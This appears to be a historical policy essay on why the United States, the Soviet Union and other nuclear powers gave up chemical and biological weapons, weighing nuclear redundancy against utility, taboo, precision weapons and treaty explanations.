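Officials did use the argument to decide how much gas to have. The notes for Kissinger in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* list what the United States would need to answer a large gas attack on the same scale. It would have to at least triple its overseas stocks, greatly enlarge those at home and spend more on protection, at a total cost of at least $2 billion to $3 billion. It would also need somewhere to store the gas, and Britain and Italy had already refused to take it. Only the Joint Chiefs favoured building this capability. Laird's office thought that deterrence required much less, because an enemy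 could not be sure what the Americans had. It called a full-scale capability "redundant at best", since nobody could ignore nuclear weapons.

Kissinger pushed the Joint Chiefs on the same point in October. When Vannoy gave the figure of 8 tons per division per day, Kissinger asked what it was for. Vannoy said the objective was to use gas alongside conventional weapons to destroy the forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. William Cargo of the State Department proposed the smaller aim of being able to retaliate until the enemy stopped using gas. Kissinger thought any sensible definition had to take account of nuclear weapons, and found it "inconceivable" that the United States would rely on gas if the Soviets attacked Western Europe.

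That is close to the redundancy argument, yet two and a half weeks later the same man recommended that Nixon keep the gas. The two positions are compatible if the gas was for smaller attacks, particularly as the government already owned the shells and the budget proposed for the coming year had no money for lethal gas munitions.

At the same meeting, Edward Proctor of the CIA gave some evidence that nuclear weapons were displacing gas on the Soviet side. He reported that the ratio of gas to tactical nuclear weapons in Soviet exercises had been falling in recent years, and he thought this was because tactical nuclear weapons had become easier to get. If he was right, Soviet planners were replacing gas as the redundancy argument predicts, but only gradually, since American officials still expected about a third of Soviet tactical warheads to be chemical.

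### Nixon decides

The National Security Council met on 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said they had little real knowledge of it. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had brought a briefing on how little the United States knew about Soviet capabilities. According to the minutes in Mauroni, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping a "modest" stock of gas as a deterrent. He said no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that had it, and cited Italy's use of it in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen.

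Wheeler's historical examples prove less than he wanted. The Ethiopians and the Yemeni royalists had neither gas nor a strong air force to retaliate with, so their cases cannot show whether a nuclear power needs gas to deter a gas attack.

Wheeler did little to defend biological weapons. He first asked to keep the existing stock and the option to make more, but later in the meeting he said that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about germs than about gas and wanted a minimal defensive programme. He said that if an enemy used germs, the United States would have to respond with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, so the country's most senior officer was already planning to answer a biological attack without biological weapons.

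Kissinger similarly said that nuclear weapons would be more cost-effective than gas in a strategic attack, so gas should be for tactical purposes. DuBridge thought it better to resort to gas than to nuclear weapons. These remarks fit the comparison of jobs above fairly well, with lethal germs used for killing populations and gas mostly for the battlefield.

Laird cared most about keeping germ weapons and gas separate. He thought germ weapons did not deter anyone, and that people who opposed them tended to oppose gas as well. He warned that the country was about to lose its ability to use gas. He wanted to renounce biological warfare and defend the chemical programme, with a plan for handling Congress and the press. Nixon agreed that public relations were very important and asked for a positive statement within days.

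The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (25 November 1969) adopted Laird's position. Officials were to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". The gas programme was meant to deter other countries from using chemical weapons, and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Stocks could stay overseas, except on Okinawa. The pledge not to use lethal gas first now also covered incapacitating chemicals, but not tear gas or herbicides. The United States renounced every form of biological warfare and limited its biological programme to defensive research.

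The pledge not to use gas first committed the United States to less than the decision on germ weapons did. Kissinger had remarked in October that such a pledge need not bother anyone, since the government could always change its mind, and it would still have the shells if it did. The biological decision was harder to reverse because Nixon also ordered plans for disposing of the stock. The review group estimated that rebuilding from scratch would take two to three years.

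In public, Nixon said he was giving up biological weapons because they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He did not say that nuclear weapons had made them unnecessary. This omission is not surprising in a statement he presented as an initiative for peace, and it is a good reason to trust the internal papers more. He also didn't mention that the United States was keeping its lethal gas.

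### Politics, Vietnam and personal advice

In *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, Tucker and Mahan (2009) traced the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2013). The declassified papers confirm that there were several motives. It is harder to establish whether those motives explain why Nixon treated germ weapons and poison gas differently.

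Public anger alone cannot explain the choice, because gas had caused most of it. Nerve gas had killed the sheep in Utah, and the quarrel over Vietnam was about tear gas and herbicides. If Nixon had only wanted to get rid of whatever embarrassed him most, he would have started with the chemical programme. The anger does explain why he was looking for something to give up in 1969, after the United States had held both nuclear and biological weapons for two decades without feeling that it had to choose between them.

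Tucker argued in 2000 that Nixon may have renounced germ weapons to deflect criticism over Vietnam while keeping the option of modernising the gas arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon. Laird's remarks on 18 November fit this well. He was trying to save the chemical programme by separating it from the germ programme, which was unpopular and less useful. He only partly succeeded. In October 1970 Congress passed a law restricting the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Mauroni blames the slow progress of modernisation that followed on Congress's failure to distinguish chemical from biological weapons.

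The personal factor was chiefly Matthew Meselson, a Harvard colleague of Kissinger's who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. They ran into each other at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the subject, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Meselson may well have made Kissinger more sceptical of germ weapons. But his later writing was also sceptical of new gas weapons, so his advice poorly explains why Nixon kept gas.

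Another motive may have been to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. Tucker found it plausible that American planners feared them as a poor man's atomic bomb, which a hostile country could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Kissinger had asked in October whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. By renouncing them, Nixon could suggest to other governments that they were not worth having, even though American trials had shown how deadly they could be. If this fear influenced the decision, nuclear weapons gave Washington a reason to want biological weapons banned everywhere, as well as making its own unnecessary. The same reasoning would apply less strongly to gas, which kills far fewer people for its weight.

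The nuclear arsenal probably made biological weapons easier to give up, but Nixon acted only when he had a political reason to and the armed forces had little attachment to these weapons. Political pressure over gas was at least as strong. It failed to end the gas programme because officials still saw a use for gas and did not want to rely on nuclear weapons instead.

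## Why did Washington and Moscow agree to destroy their chemical weapons?

In 1969 no American agency was willing to give up lethal gas and rely on nuclear weapons instead. In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush agreed to destroy most of the American stock, and in May 1991 he promised to destroy all of it. If the redundancy argument is right, officials should have become convinced in the meantime that nuclear weapons could replace gas. They discussed the idea, but for much of that time they were asking Congress for new chemical weapons.

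### Talks without inspectors

At a summit in Moscow in the summer of 1974, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to consider a joint proposal for a ban. Around then, the National Security Council staff drafted a summary of Washington's choices. The United States could buy about 7,600 tons of nerve agent in binary weapons for $333 million, or keep only its existing stock. It could also run that stock down over 10 to 15 years and rely on nuclear weapons, conventional forces and better protective equipment.

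The Joint Chiefs wanted the binary weapons. The State Department, the disarmament agency and the defence secretary's office preferred to keep the existing stock for the time being, though State and the disarmament agency hoped to abolish stocks eventually. The staff worried most that without gas the United States would lose an option between conventional and nuclear retaliation. The NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group wrote only that nuclear weapons "may or may not be as credible a deterrent" as the ability to reply with gas.

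The Soviet Union had meanwhile proposed that both sides destroy their stocks and use their own intelligence services to check on each other. Washington did not know how much gas the Soviets had or where they kept it, so it could not have told whether they were cheating.

Direct negotiations began in Geneva in August 1976. By August 1979, according to Meselson and Robinson, the two sides had agreed that states joining a ban should declare their stocks and factories, eliminate them within a fixed period, and be able to request an inspection of anything suspicious. They had not agreed on what inspectors could do. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.

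Meselson and Robinson, who favoured a ban, made a version of the redundancy argument. They thought NATO could accept some risk because its modern conventional and nuclear weapons mattered much more than gas in both deterrence and combat. But they gave equal weight to protective masks and suits. A small hidden stock is little threat to a well-protected army, so a country that cheated would have to hide a large one, which is harder. Unlike nuclear weapons, protection therefore made a ban easier to verify.

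### Reagan asks for new gas

A binary shell used two chemicals, one of which could be transported separately until the crew loaded it at the gun. About 70 percent of the payload became sarin, the same poison as before. Binary shells appealed to officials because they were safer, and officials hoped this would make it politically possible to store more gas in Europe.

Congress had resisted binary weapons from the start. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 to strike out $5.8 million for a binary plant in Arkansas, and the United States made no new gas for the rest of the decade. In February 1982 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that new nerve gas weapons were "essential to the national interest", a statement the law required before production could begin. NZPA-Reuter reported that he also wanted $705 million for chemical warfare in the coming year, up from $532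 million. The GAO complained in 1983 that the Pentagon was requesting a great deal of money while many questions about Soviet capabilities and American weapons remained unanswered.

Reagan then pursued a ban and new weapons together. In a 1984 directive, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, he ordered his negotiators to propose a worldwide treaty with "anywhere-anytime" inspections at military and government sites. In the directive he also gave high priority to modernising the American stock, arguing that this would make an agreement more likely. Bush, then vice-president, presented the draft treaty in Geneva that April. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, but it became the basis for the later negotiations.

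Reagan's view only partly supports the redundancy argument. In September 1984 he wrote in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House* (1984) that NATO's nuclear forces were "presently our most credible deterrent to chemical attack", but he added, "We must do better than that". He wanted a limited but modern stock of gas as a direct deterrent.

So Reagan accepted that nuclear weapons were deterring chemical attack, but he treated this as a problem. The word "presently" suggests that he ranked them first partly because American chemical weapons were in such poor condition. He didn't explain what was wrong with relying on nuclear weapons, but he probably had the same concern officials had raised since 1969, that a nuclear reply might turn a chemical war into a nuclear one. He was also requesting money in the letter, which gave him a strong reason to find the existing weapons inadequate.

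A commission that reviewed the programme reached a similar conclusion the next year. According to Reagan (1985), it found that the old stock was not an effective means of retaliation, and that binary weapons would be a safer and more credible deterrent and would help in negotiations. Congress finally authorised them in 1985, with conditions. In July 1986 the president certified that the administration had met the conditions on the first funds, according to the Reagan Library (1986). In October 1987 he sent Congress the certification needed to begin final assembly of the shells, and the United States began making nerve gas weapons again at a time when it had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads.

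The 1985 law also ordered the army to destroy the old stock, so American chemical disarmament began in practice as a programme to replace old gas with a smaller quantity of new gas.

### Moscow changes course

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said in Prague in April 1987 that his country had stopped making chemical weapons. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections that a state would have no right to refuse. He also invited the Geneva negotiators to Shikhany, a Soviet chemical weapons base, where in October they saw the munitions and a mobile unit for destroying them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Shevardnadze repeated in Paris in January 1989 that production had ended, and said destruction would start once a plant was ready.

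Congress had authorised the binary weapons two years before the Prague speech, so Reagan's supporters could claim that the programme had forced these concessions. But Gorbachev was making concessions on many other weapons in the same years, including nuclear missiles, and the Americans began final assembly only after he had announced his halt.

Economic strain is the usual explanation for Gorbachev's interest in disarmament generally. In the case of gas, it probably mattered because it made him want better relations with the West, which an agreement could help to bring about. The direct savings are a less convincing motive. Stopping production saved some money, but gas cost little compared with tanks and missiles, and destroying tens of thousands of tonnes safely would cost far more than leaving it in storage.

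Gorbachev's public statements don't suggest that he was counting on nuclear weapons to replace gas. In a January 1986 statement, he proposed eliminating nuclear weapons by the year 2000 and called for eliminating chemical weapons too. He may not have expected Washington to accept the nuclear part, in which case he would have kept his nuclear arsenal anyway. Soviet officials also began to speak of "reasonable sufficiency", the principle that a country needs only enough force to defend itself. That could justify cutting a huge gas stockpile, but they applied it to nuclear and conventional forces too, so it doesn't imply that one weapon could replace another.

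Some people in the Soviet military establishment evidently still wanted chemical weapons. In *The Future of Chemical Weapons* (2010), Tucker described a secret programme called Foliant, which ran from the 1970s to the early 1990s and produced a new family of nerve agents, the novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on it, said that the army adopted one as a weapon and that it was five to eight times as poisonous as VX. Some novichoks were binary, and he said that their ingredients lacked the chemical signatures inspectors would look for and that ordinary pesticide plants could make them.

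Foliant continued after Gorbachev announced the end of production and while his diplomats were negotiating a ban. The evidence comes largely from former insiders, and Tucker noted that outsiders could not tell whether Moscow ever made the agents in quantity. The Prague announcement was about production, so research alone would not have contradicted it. But if nuclear weapons had made gas pointless, the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal would seem to have had little reason to develop better gas and try to hide it from inspectors. Officials may have wanted protection in case the United States cheated, or the laboratories may have kept going simply because nobody stopped them.

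### The last 2 percent

On 23 September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze and James Baker, the American secretary of state, agreed that their governments would exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. The visits would test whether inspectors could confirm the data, a problem the negotiators of the 1970s had failed to solve.

Two days later, Bush presented the United Nations with a plan to eliminate chemical weapons. His speech gave percentages (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989), and a Pentagon paper written that November gave the tonnages.

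| American stock left | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tons, under 20 percent | Before a treaty | The Soviet Union cuts to the same level |
| 500 tons, about 2 percent | Eight years after a treaty takes effect | The Soviet Union joins it |
| None | Two years after the condition is met | Every state able to make gas joins |

Bush said that more than 20 countries had chemical weapons or could make them. Few of these countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States could have destroyed any of them with a fraction of its nuclear arsenal. Yet it proposed to keep some chemical weapons until all of these countries had signed.

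The Pentagon paper, *Implications for Change in Chemical Warfare Deterrence Strategy* (1989), judged 500 tons of gas far too little for a war with the Soviet Union, but probably "a militarily credible deterrent" in a single regional conflict. At the old planning rate for Europe, that amount would have lasted five divisions about twelve days.

The surviving draft has comments typed between its paragraphs, at least some of them from the State Department. State objected that the Pentagon wrote as if only gas could deter gas, and preferred a "triad" of conventional, nuclear and chemical weapons. Another passage, probably also State's because it uses the word "triad", says that once the stock fell to 500 tons, the United States would have to rely on nuclear and conventional forces to deter a chemical attack in Europe. It adds that a nuclear threat was unlikely to have "much credibility" against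 Third World states, and that the certainty of massive conventional retaliation would deter them better.

A nuclear threat could be less believable against a small country than against the Soviet Union, even if the small country had no nuclear weapons to reply with, because less was at stake. Soviet gas in Germany could have been part of a war for Europe, while a small country might gas a few hundred American soldiers in a war that Washington would win anyway. Few people would expect a president to destroy a city in response. Nuclear weapons were again a poor substitute for gas when the attack was small, and the officials who said so thought conventional weapons were a better one.

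The plan surely also appealed partly as a bargaining device, since a state that wanted the Americans to give up their last gas would have to join the treaty itself. But that cannot have been its whole appeal, because Pentagon staff were working out how to use and supply the 500 tons. The Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989) described one possible mix of about 38,000 artillery shells, 2,400 rockets and 2,500 bombs. Buying all three in the larger numbers planned for 2000 would cost another $2.7 billion. Commanders most wanted the bomb, called Bigeye, but Congress had twice refused money to begin producing it.

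Bush offered to cut 80 percent immediately. According to the November paper, 90 percent of the old stock was no longer militarily useful, so he could have made the cut without losing anything the army was likely to fire. The last few hundred tons are better evidence of what the government valued than this offer is.

A simpler reading of the plan is that the United States would need less gas as other countries gave up theirs. The State comments pointed out that, with the conditions Bush had attached, the United States "would not be deterring the same level of threat" after each reduction. American stocks were to shrink as other countries' did, and the nuclear arsenal played no part in the conditions. *Good News on Chemical Weapons* (Erath 2023) likewise judges that Washington had kept gas because its potential adversaries had it. If the purpose of American gas was to deter other countries'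 gas, a ban they obeyed would remove the need for it and for any substitute.

### From a partial cut to a complete ban

On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed the bilateral agreement in Washington. Each country would stop production, begin destroying its stockpile by the end of 1992 and cut it to no more than 5,000 tons by 2002, and inspectors from the other side would confirm this. The next month Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was preparing to halt American production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. There was little to halt, because only the shell was in production. Bigeye had technical problems and the rocket warhead was still in development.

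The agreement never took effect, because the two sides could not settle the details of inspection and Moscow struggled to organise and pay for destruction. By then the negotiations in Geneva for a worldwide treaty mattered more, and the 2 percent plan complicated them because other governments disliked a ban under which the superpowers could keep some gas while everyone else gave it up.

Bush dropped the plan on 13 May 1991. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) he committed the United States, once the treaty took effect, to giving up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and to destroying its entire stock within ten years, whatever other countries did. He said he was acting because the Gulf War had shown that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten people with gas as long as such weapons existed, and because he wanted to speed up the negotiations. The statement promised sanctions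 against violators and did not mention nuclear weapons.

The states whose gas had justified keeping the last 2 percent had not disarmed, and there was not yet a treaty for them to join. But the military situation had changed. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, so there was no longer a serious prospect of the large chemical war in Germany for which the Americans had built most of their stock. In the Gulf, a US-led coalition had just used conventional weapons to defeat a country with a large chemical arsenal in six weeks. American officials had also hinted at nuclear retaliation, so the victory does not show that conventional strength was enough by itself. Still, it must have made 500 tons of gas seem a small thing to give up for a treaty.

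These events fit a modified redundancy argument better than the original. American gas lost much of its purpose in Europe when the Soviet threat disappeared, and officials had come to think that conventional forces could do its job in smaller wars. Nuclear weapons remained a backup in both cases, which may have made it easier to risk giving up gas. But they had been a backup since the 1950s, so they cannot explain why Bush would take that risk in 1991 after refusing to in 1989.

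### What would replace gas?

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in the summer of 1992, and the United States signed it on 13 January 1993. The Senate took more than four years to approve it, and during that time defence officials had to explain to senators how the country would deter a gas attack without chemical weapons of its own.

General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in 1994 that deterrence would depend on strong chemical defences and the ability to bring overwhelming force to bear quickly. William Perry, the defence secretary, was more explicit about nuclear weapons in 1996, when he told senators that possible replies to a chemical attack ranged from conventional weapons, including precision-guided ones, to nuclear weapons. The official case for deterrence therefore included nuclear weapons but did not rest on them alone.

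Opponents of the treaty did not think that was enough. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called for the United States to keep chemical munitions and reserve the right to answer gas with nuclear weapons in extraordinary circumstances. This resembled State's 1989 triad. People who took the chemical threat most seriously wanted both weapons, and they would not have needed both if one made the other redundant.

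The testimony is weaker evidence about causes than it might appear, because American law already required the army to destroy the old stock, and the administration pointed out that this would happen with or without the treaty. Officials were explaining how the country would manage after a decision it had largely made. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect.

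Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in November 1997. Between those dates it came to rely more on nuclear weapons. In November 1993 it dropped the Soviet pledge not to use them first, a change that analysts commonly attribute to the weakness of its conventional forces. This is consistent with Russia seeing nuclear weapons as a replacement for other kinds of strength, possibly including chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union had decided to stop making chemical weapons more than six years before Russia dropped the pledge.

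### Destroying the stocks

The United States opened its first full-scale destruction plant in 1990, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. By the time the Convention took effect in 1997, it had destroyed only 1,434 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet Union built a plant near Chapayevsk, but local protests stopped it from opening in 1989, and Russia later needed money from the United States, Germany and other countries to build new ones.

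By the end of 2009, according to Tucker, the United States had destroyed 66 percent of its declared stock and Russia 45 percent. Both were on course to miss the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, but neither used the delay as an excuse to keep any weapons. Russia finished destroying its 39,967 tonnes on 27 September 2017, and the United States finished destroying its 27,771 tonnes on 7 July 2023. The last American munition destroyed was an M55 rocket filled with sarin, a type that planners in 1974 were keeping for a war in Europe.

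## What else could explain the end of the great powers' chemical arsenals?

So much changed for the United States between 1989 and 1991 that its decision to give up gas cannot by itself show which cause mattered most. Other nuclear powers gave up gas at different times, so they offer a better test of the redundancy argument and its three main rivals: that gas was never much use to a modern army, that a moral taboo made it illegitimate, and that precise conventional weapons replaced it.

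### A poor weapon for a modern army

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas was not effective enough. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting that grew out of the First World War. In this system, troops survive heavy firepower by hiding and spreading out, and they win by moving faster than the enemy can react. This requires expensive vehicles and radios, and junior officers who are trained and trusted to make their own decisions. Armies that cannot fight this way tend to dig in and fight slowly.

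Gas is a poor weapon for fast-moving armies. Mustard contaminates ground that the attacker wants to cross. Sarin disperses quickly, but protection against it is cheap. Devereaux estimates that a mask and suit cost roughly $500 to $600 per soldier, less than a rifle, while protection against high explosive requires heavy armour.

The First World War partly supports him. According to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), the armies used 124,000 tonnes of gas, which killed 90,000 people, or about one for every 1.4 tonnes. Erath writes that gas has had a reputation for limited military value ever since. But gas caused about a million casualties in all, and soldiers in hospital could not fight. Russia, whose troops had little protection, suffered 425,000 of those casualties.

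If Devereaux is right, the richest and best-trained armies should have lost interest in gas first, whether or not they had nuclear weapons, and weak armies should have kept using it against other weak armies. The pattern of use fits this well. Iraq found gas useful against Iranian infantry, and Syria's government used it in a civil war of long sieges. Devereaux points out that the Syrian air force's alternative to gas was often a barrel of explosive and scrap metal, not a guided bomb.

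Devereaux's explanation fits the pattern of possession less well. He thinks the superpowers spent the Cold War looking for a use for gas and never found one. But the United States kept its gas after Nixon's no-first-use pledge of 1969, which Devereaux treats as the end of American doubts, and made more under Reagan. The Soviet Union had the world's largest stock, even though Devereaux lists its Deep Battle doctrine among the fast methods of war that leave no room for gas. Soviet planners may have misjudged the weapon for decades, but they may also have valued the burden that masks and suits impose on troops who survive, which Devereaux mostly leaves out.

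His argument also partly overlaps with the redundancy argument. He concludes that in a war between the superpowers, either conventional weapons would have been enough or the two sides would have gone on to nuclear ones, so nuclear weapons are part of his reason for thinking that gas had no role.

### A taboo

Richard Price, a political scientist, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that usefulness cannot explain why gas was treated differently from other weapons. People denounced crossbows, firearms and submarines when these were new, but armed forces got used to all of them. Price thought gas differed partly because diplomats had outlawed it early. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, before any army relied on such shells.

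The armies that broke the promise in 1915 still looked for legal excuses. According to the Carnegie Council, both sides argued that their shells were lawful because the casing could also injure someone. Price thought such arguments kept the ban alive, since a government that claims an exception accepts that there is a rule.

A taboo could also make a weapon less useful. If officers expect that politicians will never let them use gas, they have little reason to train with it or plan well for its use, so it will look like a poor weapon. Some of the evidence for Devereaux's argument could therefore also support Price's.

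If Price is right, we would expect governments to be ashamed of their chemical weapons, and India behaved as if it was. According to Poor Toulabi, India's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva said in 1979 that India had no chemical weapons, and in 1992 India and Pakistan signed a declaration saying that neither had any. In 1997 India declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard gas. Governments normally keep weapons secret, but a stock meant to deter an enemy is of little use if the enemy believes the denials. Embarrassment explains the denials better than military secrecy does, unless the mustard gas was an old stock that nobody intended to use.

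Devereaux objects that the states that destroyed their chemical weapons are not very squeamish. The United States, Russia, China and India have all stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster bombs, weapons they still expect to need. He concludes that governments ban a weapon only once it is nearly useless to the great powers.

This is a good objection to the idea that moral disgust is enough to get rid of any weapon. It is weaker against Price, who tried to explain why gas in particular acquired a stigma that other cruel weapons escaped. The larger problem for Price is that the stigma applied mostly to using gas, and the great powers kept huge stocks of it for more than sixty years after the Geneva Protocol. A taboo that old cannot by itself explain why they gave the stocks up around 1990.

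### Precise conventional weapons

Planners wanted gas partly because they could not reliably hit small targets. Gas spreads over a wide area, so it can force an air base's crews into protective suits even if every bomb misses the runway. A guided bomb can hit the runway itself, the fuel store or a particular shelter. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that new conventional weapons were approaching weapons of mass destruction in their effects.

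Devereaux argues that strong armies do not gas even weak opponents, who would be vulnerable to it, because precision weapons let them win without it. He contrasts the siege of Aleppo, where fighting lasted four years, with the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, where American, British and Iraqi forces took the city in less than two months. He admits that Fallujah was smaller. The difference in airpower, training and numbers was also so great that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of guided bombs in particular.

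If precision weapons replaced gas, states should have given up gas from about the 1970s onwards, beginning with those that had the best guided weapons. The American decision to give it up in 1991 fits, though fewer than one in ten of the bombs that coalition aircraft dropped on Iraq that year were guided. Russia does not fit well, because it agreed to destroy its gas in the 1990s even though it was far behind in guided weapons. Precision weapons also cannot fully replace gas, because they can punish an enemy for using it but cannot force his soldiers to wear masks, as the threat of gas does.

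### Britain gives up gas early

Britain is the best case for the redundancy argument. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and, according to a British Academy chronology, agreed in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, after the Cabinet discussed the morality and the cost. In July 1956 the first operational Valiant bombers arrived, and the Cabinet's defence committee decided to abandon offensive work on chemical and biological weapons.

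When a member of Parliament asked in 1995 why Britain had given up its chemical weapons, a defence minister replied that the government had acted after a "reassessment of the most effective deterrents to aggression" and within what the country could afford (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1995). Officials put more weight on money in their private guidelines about which old files to keep secret. They warned that the motive in the files often "was economic rather than the unilateral enthusiasm for arms control" that governments had since emphasised, according to The Independent's *Cabinet defied over chemical warfare*. Walker (2016), in *Britain and Disarmament*, a history based on government archives, blames economic pressure and the nuclear programme itself.

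A nuclear programme can lead a government to give up chemical weapons in two ways. Nuclear weapons may do the same job, as the redundancy argument says, or the programme may just use up the money. In the second case, the government could give up chemical weapons that its armed forces still wanted and that nuclear weapons could not replace.

In 1963 British ministers reversed the decision to give up gas and agreed to acquire it for retaliation, in response to new research and intelligence, pressure from NATO and changes in strategic thinking. By then Britain had hydrogen bombs and aircraft to drop them, so a large nuclear arsenal had not ended the demand for gas. But the government had also cancelled plans for a range of tactical nuclear warheads, the closest nuclear substitute for gas on a battlefield. That cancellation may help explain why interest in gas revived.

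Britain never fully carried out the 1963 decision. *The British nerve agent debate* (King, 2019) describes stark divisions between defence officials and politicians, and clashes between moral values and military usefulness. The Chiefs of Staff did not drop their long-standing call for nerve agents until 1976. So senior officers still wanted nerve agents more than twenty years after Britain got the bomb, but politicians kept declining to provide them.

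British politicians could refuse a chemical arsenal of their own partly because the Americans had one. The minister's 1995 answer in Hansard included the view that, until there was a ban, "some retaliatory capability within NATO was a necessary deterrent". In practice that meant mainly American gas, although Britain had not consulted the United States in 1956 and later refused to store American stocks. Britain therefore replaced its own gas with a combination of British nuclear weapons and American gas, and the redundancy argument explains only the role of the nuclear weapons.

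### Four states with later or stranger endings

France tested its first bomb in 1960, relied heavily on nuclear deterrence and put short-range nuclear missiles into service in 1974. According to Poor Toulabi, it still went on developing, making and storing gas until at least the mid-1980s. A Stockholm research institute estimated the stock at about 435 tons, without giving a source. In 1987 the government announced a plan to make binary nerve agents. If nuclear weapons made gas redundant, France should have dropped it early.

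President François Mitterrand reportedly suspended the plan later that year because he expected a worldwide treaty. In September 1988 he told the United Nations that France had no chemical weapons and would renounce making them once the treaty took effect. His foreign minister wrote the following April that France was still doing research to keep up a capability. This points to the treaty rather than the bomb as the reason France renounced chemical weapons. France had had the bomb for 28 years by 1988, and a government that thought gas worthless would hardly have planned to make more or kept up the research.

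India's mustard is weaker evidence, because nobody outside the government seems to know where it came from. Some writers think it was left over from the Second World War. Poor Toulabi doubts this, since old mustard would have lost its strength and India could have declared it as abandoned. India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996 and declared the stock the next year, 23 years after its first nuclear test but one year before it tested nuclear weapons openly. The treaty explains that date just as well as the redundancy argument, on which India gave up gas as its nuclear arsenal became usable. The treaty also explains why so many other states acted at the same time.

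China's case is even harder to interpret. When China joined the Convention in 1997, it declared two former gas factories, but it has not said publicly when it closed them. American intelligence judged in 1983 that China had a "small, though not militarily significant" capability. The case would support the redundancy argument if the factories closed soon after China's first nuclear test in 1964, but would count against it if they closed in the 1990s.

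The order of events in South Africa doesn't fit the redundancy argument. The country finished its first nuclear device in 1979 and approved a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, two years later. It had dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991 but didn't close Project Coast until 1993.

The programme's purpose explains this. In a 1977 army manual, the chemist J. P. de Villiers wrote that South African troops faced no threat of a gas attack, but that the army might benefit from using irritating and lethal agents against internal enemies. Project Coast made about 20 tons of CR, a powerful tear gas, and from 1987 small quantities of lethal poisons for assassination and sabotage. Nuclear weapons could not replace these agents for breaking up crowds or poisoning dissidents. The programme ended as white minority rule was ending and the Convention was about to open for signature.

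Assassination may also explain why Russia did not give up its chemical weapons completely. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was attacked with a novichok in Salisbury, England, in 2018, inspectors found that the agent was very pure. Poor Toulabi therefore counts Russia as still holding chemical weapons, regardless of what it had declared. A few grams of nerve agent cannot replace an army's stockpile, but the attack shows that the great powers' reasons for wanting chemical weapons did not all disappear at the same time.

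### The Soviet germ programme

American officials argued in 1969 that nuclear weapons probably made lethal germ weapons redundant in an all-out war. The Soviet Union had about 15,000 nuclear warheads when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and about 40,000 by the mid-1980s, by common estimates. If the redundancy argument were right, the Soviet Union should have been happy to give up its germ weapons.

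The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Around 1973 its leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had employed tens of thousands of people and that some of its agents were meant for long-range missiles. Outside researchers have been able to confirm the programme's size but have had trouble confirming the missile plans. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and banned it.

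The Soviet germ weapons programme grew even though nuclear weapons may well have made it redundant. Alibek said that his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet biologists also wanted money for modern genetics, and some, notably Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that it had military uses. Neither motive required germs to do anything that nuclear weapons could not.

The other explanations do not account for the Soviet germ weapons programme much better. American trials had shown that germ weapons could work, so low utility is not an obvious reason for any country to give them up, but the Soviet Union had no clear need for them either. Moscow lied about the programme because of the taboo, but did not stop it. The development of precision weapons does not explain much here, because they are of little use for killing whole populations.

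The United States and the Soviet Union both had vast nuclear arsenals and had signed the same treaty, so something else must explain why only the United States gave up germ weapons. Nixon had critics to satisfy and armed forces that cared little about these weapons. The Soviet scientists and military had a secret budget and no such critics. Having a substitute made it possible to give up germ weapons, but someone in power also had to want to do so.

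### When states gave up, and why it was gas

The table measures each gap from a state's first nuclear device. The nuclear dates are widely accepted, though South Africa's is for an untested device. The end dates are much less certain.

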